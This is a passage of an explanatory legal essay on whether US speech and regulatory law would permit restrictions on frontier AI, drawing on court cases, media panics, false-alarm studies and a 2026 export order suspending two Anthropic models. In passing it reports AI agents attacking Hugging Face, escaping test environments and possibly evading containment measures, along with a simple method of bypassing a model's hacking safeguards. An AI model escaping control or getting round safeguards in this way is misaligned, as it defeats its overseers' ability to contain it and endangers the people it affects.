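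The demand that harms be "real, not merely conjectural" comes from Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion in *Turner*. But Kennedy also wrote that lawmakers often have to forecast events without complete evidence, and that courts owe their predictions "substantial deference". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this passage in the TikTok case. A harm can thus be real enough for intermediate scrutiny before it has happened. The deference had limits, however, and the justices sent *Turner* back because the record did not yet show that broadcasters were in serious danger. After another 18 months of fact-finding, they upheld the rule in 1997 by five votes to four, finding that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

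In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court went further by allowing a prediction to justify restricting speech. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign terrorist organizations, including training and expert advice. An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The government argued that even this help would free resources for violence and lend the organization legitimacy. The Court accepted this argument by a vote of six to three.

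Breyer dissented in that case, but a year later, in *Brown*, he cited it as an example of a restriction surviving strict scrutiny. The majority in the earlier case had deferred to the government because threats to national security change, information about them is hard to get, and the effects of particular conduct are difficult to assess. People who want limits on frontier AI say much the same about AI. But the government's prediction concerned organizations it had already designated as terrorist, and it did not have to show that a new kind of danger existed.

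A 2024 law prohibited companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways of gathering intelligence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without finding that China had ever used TikTok to gather intelligence, and no justice dissented. Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over data, TikTok collected a great deal of data, and China had spent years assembling data on Americans for its intelligence services. Congress could reasonably infer from these facts that China might use TikTok for the same purpose.

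The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data collection had nothing to do with the content of the videos. The government also feared that China would secretly manipulate what users saw, but the justices found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the fear of manipulation, since editors of all kinds make choices they don't disclose. He doubted that the law was content-neutral but voted to uphold it, partly because the government had spent years studying the problem and negotiating with TikTok before turning to such a drastic remedy.

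### What separates the cases

The table compares the four disputes on two points that might explain the results.

| Case | What the law restricted | Content-based? | National security? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Turner* (1994, 1997) | Cable operators' choice of channels | No | No | Upheld on a fuller record |
| *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | Training and advice for terrorist groups | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
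| *Brown* (2011) | Sale of violent games to minors | Yes | No | Struck down |
| *TikTok* (2025) | Foreign control of an app | No | Yes | Upheld |

Only California in *Brown* had neither a content-neutral law nor a threat to national security. It is less clear how much either factor helps on its own. A column in the ABA Journal links the deference in the TikTok case to foreign policy and national security. The justices did stress that context, but they took the rule of deference from *Turner*, where the danger was that local television stations would go out of business. A state that limited the size of training runs, regardless of what the models might write, could therefore ask for deference without claiming expertise in national security. If it prohibited models from discussing a subject, it would face the burden that California could not meet.

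The evidence in the two cases differed in kind as well as in strength. Children had been playing violent games for years, so researchers could look for the harm directly, and they found little. When people have long been exposed to a supposed danger, weak results are evidence against it. Congress could not test for harm from TikTok this way, because the event it feared depended on a future decision in Beijing. It relied instead on evidence about China's legal powers, past behavior and access to the data, and the Court accepted a harm that was plausible but had not been observed.

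This partly supports the case for limits on AI. The attack on Hugging Face and the reported escapes from test environments are evidence for some of the steps by which people might lose control of frontier AI. But the inference from these incidents to a permanent loss of control is much larger than the one in the TikTok case, from holding data to handing it over. The U.S. Supreme Court also stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

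### Stopping publication in advance

Prior restraints are harder to justify than other limits on speech, even in matters of national security. In June 1971, the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them, predicting damage to diplomacy and the war effort. The Supreme Court refused, 6–3. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that every prior restraint faces a heavy presumption of invalidity and that the government had not overcome it.

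The justices in the majority explained their votes separately. Potter Stewart could not say that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Even Brennan was asking for a prediction, since a court has to act before the harm occurs to prevent it. But he wanted the prediction to be nearly certain, and nobody can predict the harms of a future AI system with that much confidence.

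Eight years later, a federal judge in Wisconsin accepted a much less certain prediction. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from interviews and unclassified sources, and the magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was obstructing public debate. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical details. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster, though he acknowledged that it was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building the weapon would still take great resources.

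Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect. He considered the second risk so much worse that he granted the injunction despite his doubts. He also pointed to the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had expressly authorized injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. The government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case, and some of the justices had thought that important.

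The injunction failed to keep the information secret. In September 1979, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. The episode shows that restraining one publisher may achieve little when others can work out the same information independently. It doesn't prove that Warren misjudged the risk, because publishing the article could have been reckless even if it turned out well.

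Warren's reasoning is the closest an American court has come, in a speech case, to the argument for stopping AI development because the possible loss is so large. It is a weak precedent because it comes from a preliminary order by one trial judge, and the case ended before an appeals court ruled on it. Warren also faced an easier question than a judge in an AI case would. Nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, so he only had to estimate how much the article would help someone build one, whereas the destructive power of frontier AI is itself in dispute.

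### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the letter as an export control directive. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and only a limited group of customers could use it.

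Anthropic says the government cited "national security authorities", but its statement doesn't name a statute. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

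The letter did not specify the threat either. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. As the company describes it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. All this is the account of a company defending its product, and officials may have known more than they told it.

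Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, so Americans lost access too, even though the order applied only to foreigners. Its other models stayed available. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access.

Nine days later, The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic! Satanologist stress-tests the First Amendment!* (2026) included the charge that the export controls worked as "a prior restraint or a licensing system". The newsletter, which is close to FIRE, complained that the public still did not know the specific threat or the statute. The best precedent for the charge is the withdrawn *Bernstein* decision on export licenses for encryption code. But Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish code for others to read, while the order against Anthropic cut off a running service that could find weaknesses in software.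 The government could argue that it was restricting a tool, as it does when it controls exports of other sensitive technology.

Foreign organizations operating abroad also have no First Amendment rights, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the TikTok case. The speech claim is therefore strongest for people inside the country, especially the Americans who could no longer use the models. Even if a court recognized that claim, it might well treat the order as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, which would give the government some deference.

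The government would struggle to earn that deference with the evidence Anthropic describes. Congress passed the TikTok law by large majorities, after years of negotiation and on a public record the company could contest. The justices set aside the classified evidence in that case, and Gorsuch objected to secret evidence in general. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter without details. If other models could find the same flaws, the government would also have to explain why it had singled out two products from one company. California had no good answer to that kind of question in *Brown*, but Congress could justify singling out TikTok by pointing to Chinese control of it.

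The choice of target also matters because Anthropic's relationship with the government had already broken down. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports. In EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, and give the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as their example. This dispute does not prove that the export order was a punishment. If a court found that it was, the order's neutral wording would not make it lawful, because the government may not use a security rule to punish a company for its views.

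Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it did not argue that they must wait for an attack. It objected that a narrow bypass is too little evidence for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new frontier model. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues more broadly that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. The kind of statute Anthropic wants could set such limits and still let officials act on a prediction of harm.

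## The comparison with past panics over new media

Premise 2 of the "imagined fears" argument is that past predictions of this kind were mostly wrong. Its defenders usually point to media panics, in which a new medium causes public alarm that later evidence shows was exaggerated. The campaigns against comic books and violent video games are among the best-documented examples. The leading critic of comics had altered his evidence. Researchers still disagree about the effects of violent games, but the effects in dispute are small.

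### Comic books

In the early 1950s, American publishers regularly put out more than 600 comic book titles. Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that nearly all elementary-school children read them and that sales of new issues approached a billion a year. Teachers, librarians, police officers and religious leaders campaigned against comics. Their most prominent ally was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who could support the campaign with case studies of children.

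In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), Wertham argued that crime comics corrupt the young. He used the term so broadly that it covered *Superman* and stories about cartoon animals hitting each other on the head. He also thought Wonder Woman's golden lasso was perverse and saw homosexuality in Batman's friendship with Robin, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*. He opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales of crime comics to children. The National Education Association made *Seduction* its book of the year, and the sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in the *New York Times*.

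In the same year, a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held televised hearings on comics. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* reports that about 200 children wrote to the senators to defend their reading, and some pointed out that Poe and Shakespeare had also written about murder. The Child Study Association of America, which had accepted that children need exciting stories, moved toward a stricter position as the controversy grew, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries.

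Publishers responded by forming an association and adopting the Comics Code, which set strict rules on drug use, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority. The code nearly destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), published by the comics advocacy group CBLDF. Batman gained a love interest, Batwoman, to dispel suspicions about his relationship with Robin.

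For decades, nobody could properly check Wertham's claims because his book had no citations and his papers at the Library of Congress were closed to nearly all researchers until 2010. Tilley went there that year to find the many letters from librarians that he had implied he received, but she found about a dozen. She also noticed that the book's quotations from children did not match his case notes.

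Wertham called one of his cases, a 13-year-old boy on probation for sexually abusing another boy, "a special devotee of Batman". According to the notes, the boy preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other boy had earlier assaulted him. Carlisle, a 15-year-old gang member, appears in the book as what seem to be five different boys, and Wertham left out his remark that he had learned about robbery from the movies. Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, aged 13, without mentioning her reading disability, her gang membership or that she had run away. He had never met Dorothy, who was a colleague's patient. Tilley (2012), in *Seducing the Innocent*, concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

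Her findings discredit Wertham, but they don't show whether comics harmed anyone. Some indirect evidence suggests that comics mattered little. Wertham's work helped bring about restrictive laws, yet adolescent aggression remained a serious problem, as the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) notes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. Too much else changed in those years for this to settle the question.

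### Radio and video games

Radio had caused a similar alarm before the war. Americans owned about 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Mary Preston, a pediatrician, studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She wrote that many of them listened the way an alcoholic drinks.

Writers on AI more often mention Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about an alien invasion, *The War of the Worlds*. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* says that the Federal Communications Commission received hundreds of complaints urging it to step in. Neither Welles nor the broadcaster faced formal consequences, and the predictions of harm did not come true. FIRE accepts that the program caused a panic, but the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few people were listening and that newspapers,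 which competed with radio for advertising, exaggerated scattered reports of fright. If they are right, people who feared that radio could terrify a nation were relying on a panic that mostly did not happen.

Researchers had far more data on video games. People feared that violent games make young players violent, but in *Brown* the Supreme Court found the evidence too weak to uphold California's law. Studies have continued since the ruling, and psychologists still disagree about them.

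Some researchers find that violent video games increase aggression. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites studies that followed players over time and found that habitual play predicted later aggression, even after adjusting for players' initial aggression. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* lists three meta-analyses, each pooling many earlier studies, that linked violent games to aggression. Both papers acknowledge that the typical effect is not large.

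Others think even this overstates the effect. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, another meta-analysis, reports that the long-term effects are near zero and that larger ones tend to come from studies with weaker methods. Its analysis plan was registered in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to choose, even unconsciously, the method that gives the result they expect. According to the paper, preregistered studies have been much less likely to find that violent games cause aggression.

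Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, objected that earlier experiments had measured only short-term effects, which probably reflected violent ideas still fresh in the players' minds. They measured people's aggression, empathy, impulsivity and mental health before and after a long period of violent gaming, and found no significant effect on aggression.

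The two sides disagree about whether the effect is small or close to zero. Much of what they measure is hostile thoughts and feelings, which are very different from violent crime. The original fear was exaggerated, although it may have contained a little truth.

### Why the alarm keeps returning

Orben thinks these episodes follow a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, especially among children, and people blame it for some existing social problem.
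2. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look protective, and leave it to scientists to find an answer.
3. Researchers start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory that carries over from the previous technology. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later ask which children, which content and how much.
4. Before they reach a useful answer, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

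Orben compares the researchers to Sisyphus, who had to roll the same boulder up a hill forever. Her explanation both supports and weakens premise 2. In her account, a panic ends because a new technology appears and people stop worrying about the old one, not because of evidence. A list of forgotten panics therefore includes fears that researchers never properly tested.

She also suggests that experts recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while others monitor the results and correct mistakes. She calls the precautionary principle extreme, and quotes a passage in which Wertham compared children to plants and recommended spraying the whole field as a precaution. But she expects that somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology. Borrowing an argument from David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology, she warns that by the time the harm is clear, people may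 depend on the technology too much to change it easily.

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst who favors light regulation, calls these episodes "technopanics". In a 2013 law review article, he described them as intense public, political and academic reactions to new media or technologies, especially those that young people use. He blamed nostalgia, generational differences, and the journalists and campaigners who benefit from bad news. He worried that exaggerated threats would lead to precautionary rules that block useful inventions.

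Both writers explain why people become alarmed, but people can be alarmed for bad reasons and still be right. A parent may distrust a new drug out of nostalgia, and the drug may still cause birth defects. Motives can also bias people toward dismissing concerns, since a company has an interest in calling concern about its product a panic.

### The comparison in the AI debate

Barthold's section on "AI panic" is more cautious than his list of old panics suggests. He says that fear of AI "is not baseless" and that he cannot offer general reassurance. He limits his case to AI as a medium of expression and considers two main possibilities. If AI is a capable but ordinary technology, it will be another useful medium. If it greatly changes what people think, he would treat it as Americans eventually learned to treat Marxism, by trusting people to judge the ideas for themselves. Both possibilities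 concern what people read and believe, so neither addresses what AI agents do.

On 24 March 2026, FIRE held a discussion in Manhattan about recurring demands to control new media. The speakers included Barthold and Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who co-wrote a book against the campaign over violent games. In its introduction, FIRE claimed that efforts to prevent perceived harms often expand beyond their original aims. That can happen even when the original fear was justified, so the claim supports premise 3, about the downsides of restriction, more than premise 2.

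FIRE has since used *Brown* to attack California's SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", whose main requirements take effect in July 2027. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbots from encouraging minors to commit suicide or use drugs, flattering them excessively, or claiming to have a special understanding of them. The default settings must prevent the chatbot from remembering a minor's conversations and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. FIRE argues that nobody would accept such rules for books or ordinary conversation, and that the Court has already refused to treat an interactive medium differently.

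The comparison with games is reasonable because much of the law concerns what a chatbot tells a child. But unlike most games, a chatbot can bring up what a lonely teenager confided the night before. Families had blamed chatbots for teenagers' deaths before California acted, so the law was not a response to purely imagined harm. It is less clear whether a two-hour limit would help.

Reason's *What the Past Can Teach Us About Our AI Fears* compares worries about AI fakes in the 2024 election campaign to the fear of faked photographs in the 1910s, which led to calls for a ban that Congress did not adopt. The article predicted that the worries about AI would look similarly exaggerated. It cites a robocall imitating President Joe Biden, which people quickly recognized as a poor fake. The authorities identified and fined the man responsible.

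The most direct comparison is with earlier warnings about AI itself. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Its research director at the time was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and wants governments to coordinate limits on powerful models. James Czerniawski, who opposes slowing AI development, brings up the episode in The Blaze (2026) because of that connection. "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization", he writes, and today the model looks primitive.

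OpenAI had not predicted that it would. It had predicted fake news and spam, and it released the full model later the same year. The episode suggests that OpenAI overestimated what people would do with one early model, and the result was a delay of several months. It is weak evidence about systems that can do far more. The fear of impersonation was also partly right, as the Biden robocall shows, although that harm was minor and did not come from GPT-2. Czerniawski's conclusion is fairly moderate. He says failed predictions should make people demand evidence for new ones, and he agrees that the 2026 break-ins need serious investigation. He thinks developers should respond by fixing their test environments, training models to respect boundaries and improving monitoring, without slowing the whole industry.

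### Which past cases to count

All these writers are choosing a reference class, the group of past cases they use to judge how a new case is likely to turn out. Fears about AI look weak if that class is new media and stronger if it is dangerous products.

A comic book can only do harm through its reader, who may be bored by it, disagree with it, or have a parent who explains it. Orben points out that children vary widely in how they respond to media, which is one reason sweeping predictions about media effects tend to fail. AI agents can act without convincing anyone, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so the history of comics is nearly useless for judging whether they will escape control, though it does help in judging whether chatbots will corrupt the young. Instructions for building a weapon fall between these cases, because a person has to carry them out but may not need persuading.

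AI also differs from comics in that some of the strongest warnings about it come from people who build it, whereas comics publishers did not warn that their product might be catastrophic. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, says that the companies are "gambling with our lives". Czerniawski is suspicious of such warnings, noting that large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors and that alarm about AI has become a way to gain fame and influence. Those are reasons to discount what insiders say, but a company that describes its product as dangerous also helps people who want to sue or restrict it. Insiders' warnings deserve some weight because they know the systems well, although they have not all had access to the same evidence.

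Another flaw in the usual list of panics is that it includes only scares that turned out to be wrong. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and in the 1920s public health experts warned against adding lead to petrol. Companies kept selling asbestos and leaded petrol for decades. Nobody now calls those warnings panics, so a list of panics cannot show how often warnings about new technologies are right.

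Some warnings also look foolish only because people acted on them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a report on early warnings about hazards, gives the example of nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. A ban would have increased the risk of botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and add a substance that stops nitrosamines from forming. After a year of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Two critics of regulation later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

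Anyone can credit a precaution with preventing a disaster that never came. A defender of the Comics Code could have claimed that it prevented a wave of delinquency. The claim about bacon is more believable because inspectors could measure the dangerous compounds. Scientists adopted safety rules for early research on recombinant DNA and no disaster followed, but nobody can make such a measurement in that case.

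### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner also tried to find out how often governments regulate a danger that does not exist. The editors of an earlier volume on ignored warnings had asked industry representatives for examples, but no suitable ones emerged. For a review first published as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature for claims of over-regulation and health scares, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases. Most of the cases came from only four works.

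They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their full list of cases gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
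| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the safety of eating irradiated food, and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The paper concludes that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

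The 88 cases were ones that critics had already described as overreactions, not a random sample of warnings, so the study does not show that only 4 warnings in 88 are false. Critics presumably chose examples they found convincing, so the fact that only four held up is awkward for them. But the study's definition of a false warning also excludes some fears that were plainly mistaken. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism, yet that scare is not one of the four because no government stopped the vaccinations. This definition makes sense in a study of regulation, but premise 2 is about whether predictions come true.

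The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. If we count only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, 4 of 32 alarms were false, or about 13 percent. If all the unsettled risks turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the figure would be 36 of 64, or about 56 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the review whether false alarms are rare or common among the cases it covers.

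Cox (2007) also disputes the count of real risks, arguing in *Regulatory False Positives* that the review called many highly uncertain risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. For instance, he says it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Such methods would make false alarms hard to find even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

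The swine flu scare of 1976 shows that a false alarm can lead to deaths. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. Scientists identified a new flu strain that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the program over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

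Hansen and Tickner still doubt that Ford's decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic could have killed. It is fair to judge a decision separately from its outcome, but the advisers overlooked a cheaper precaution. One of them had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The committee never seriously discussed this at its meeting, apparently because its leaders feared that distribution would take too long.

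The 88 cases in the review concern chemicals, food, medicine and the environment, not books, films or games, so they do not show that Wertham or the campaign against video games was right. A substance can injure people whatever they think of it, and in that respect the cases resemble the feared actions of AI agents more closely than comic books do. The comparison is still imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a chemical, might look for a way around the measures meant to contain it.

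### How much a poor record should count

Suppose that premise 2 is true and only one alarm in ten about a new technology is sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much this should matter once there is evidence about a particular case. In its simplest form, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is if the alarm is sound

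Imagine 100 alarms, of which 10 are true and 90 are false. A test result appears in half of the true cases and a tenth of the false ones, so it is five times as likely when the alarm is true. It will appear in 5 true cases and 9 false ones. An alarm with that result therefore has a 5 in 14 chance of being true, or about 36 percent. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 5 are 5 to 9.

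The alarm is still more likely to be false than sound because of the poor record of past alarms, but keeping the estimate at one in ten would ignore the evidence. The record sets the starting probability, which new evidence can change. In a different reference class, where half of all alarms were sound, the same test result would raise the probability from 50 to about 83 percent. If only one alarm in a hundred were sound, it would raise the probability to just under 5 percent.

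The factor of five matters as much as the starting point, and not all apparent evidence justifies a factor that large. Worried parents and a best-selling book accompany false alarms about as often as justified ones, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. Wertham's case studies would have provided some evidence if he had reported them honestly, but he didn't, and the public could not know that. This is a good reason to give less weight to evidence that outsiders cannot check, whether it comes from a psychiatrist or an AI company.

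People can also easily count the same evidence twice. A second, independent test result of equal strength would raise the 36 percent to about 74 percent. But if two AI agents escape from the same badly configured test environment, the second escape adds much less evidence than the first, because one developer mistake could explain both.

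## When regulators may act before harm is proved

Outside speech law, American and European governments routinely act before harm is proved. The standard of proof varies widely by statute. A few laws require actual harm first, as premise 4 of the "imagined fears" argument does. Others require a company to show that its product is safe before it can be sold.

### Lead in petrol

Refiners had been adding lead to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American petrol contained it. Everyone agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old lead paint, so researchers could not isolate the damage done by lead from petrol.

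The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency found a "significant risk of harm", particularly to children in cities, and ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to half a gram per gallon over five years. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued. They argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable, and that it had to assess lead from petrol separately from lead from other sources.

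In *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed with the companies, but the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it, so a law against endangerment must allow action before anyone is hurt. He also refused to set a fixed probability threshold. In his view, danger combines the chance of a harm with its severity, so officials may act on a smaller chance when the harm would be greater.

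Wright relied on a case from the year before, in which a mining company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Another appeals court had found a danger to health based on a medical theory that was "acceptable but unproved". Because the risk was somewhat remote, that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering an immediate halt. The EPA had likewise chosen a gradual reduction over a ban.

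The opinion also explains why certainty would have come too late. Some effects of low doses might appear only after a lifetime of exposure, and heavy emissions had begun at most 20 years earlier. Everyone breathed the same air, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically poison volunteers to get results sooner. Wright therefore let the EPA draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and suspected relationships between facts, but it had to justify those conclusions rationally and could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

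The same statute set a stricter rule for its main program, which required every state to meet national air standards regardless of cost. Before regulating a pollutant under that program, the EPA had to find an actual "adverse effect" on health. Congress can thus write something like premise 4 into law, and here it did so for the more disruptive measure.

Four judges dissented, and a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter observed that Wright went to great lengths to play down how unusual this kind of prediction was in ordinary judicial review. Later evidence supported the EPA. Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that average blood lead in the US population had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded petrol. But the EPA already knew that lead was poisonous and had to estimate the effect of a dose,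 whereas an agency worried about people losing control of AI would have to defend several uncertain steps.

### The Benzene case

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court required more of another agency. Benzene, a common industrial chemical, can cause leukemia in workers who breathe enough of it. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered its exposure limit for benzene from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had ample evidence of harm well above the old limit but very little at or below it. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit that industry could manage.

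Five justices voted to strike down the new limit on benzene exposure, though not all for the same reasons. In the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) held that OSHA first had to find that the existing level of exposure posed a significant risk. Scientists had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected causes of cancer, and the agency's policy would have let it impose enormous costs for little visible benefit. The benzene rule would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. In one part of the oil industry, it would have cost $82,000 for each worker protected.

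Stevens gave two examples to explain what he meant by a significant risk. If the odds were one in a billion that someone would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly would not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapor would be fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. The second risk is a million times the first, and he left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, so it does not bind later courts, but OSHA has since used one in a thousand as a rough guide.

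The ruling is less favorable to the "imagined fears" argument than it first appears. Stevens said OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or calculate an exact probability. It could make cautious assumptions as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, and it could err on the side of overprotecting workers. It had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, which is a much lower standard than showing that a worker would more likely than not get cancer.

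An industry witness estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that is one death for every 2,000 workers, half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA lost because it had dismissed this estimate without making a finding of its own. The justices did not say that the risk was too small to regulate.

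*Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* recounts that Stevens said at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA adopted the 1-part limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. If the estimate was sound, requiring a finding delayed a useful protection by nine years. But the requirement also led to a better-supported rule, and without that requirement OSHA could have treated every suspected carcinogen the same way.

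An agency that restricted frontier AI because nobody had proved the models safe would repeat OSHA's mistake, unless Congress had told it to reason that way. It would do better to state which capability it feared, what tests had shown, and why the remaining risk was too high. It would also need clear authority. Mark and Scher expect this to require a new law, because under the "major questions" doctrine, courts want explicit permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

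Courts also defer less to agencies than they did in *Ethyl*, where Wright gave great weight to the EPA's reading of its statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still give agencies considerable deference on scientific predictions within their expertise. A future AI agency would therefore find it easier to defend its forecast than a broad reading of its own powers.

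### Making the developer prove safety

Stevens noted that Congress sometimes moves the burden of proof to the party that wants to sell a substance. Drug approval is the most familiar example. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs permission to test the drug on people, usually in progressively larger trials, and must submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the results leave serious doubt about whether the drug is safe and effective, the FDA refuses approval, even if it has not proved that the drug would harm anyone.

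Nuclear power is regulated in a similar way. A company has traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another license to operate it, and the reactor must have features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest comparable duties for AI developers, such as keeping a dangerous model off outside networks and preventing anyone, including the model, from copying its weights out of the company. They would like regulators to be able to examine a system before it is trained, before its weights are released, and before the public gets access.

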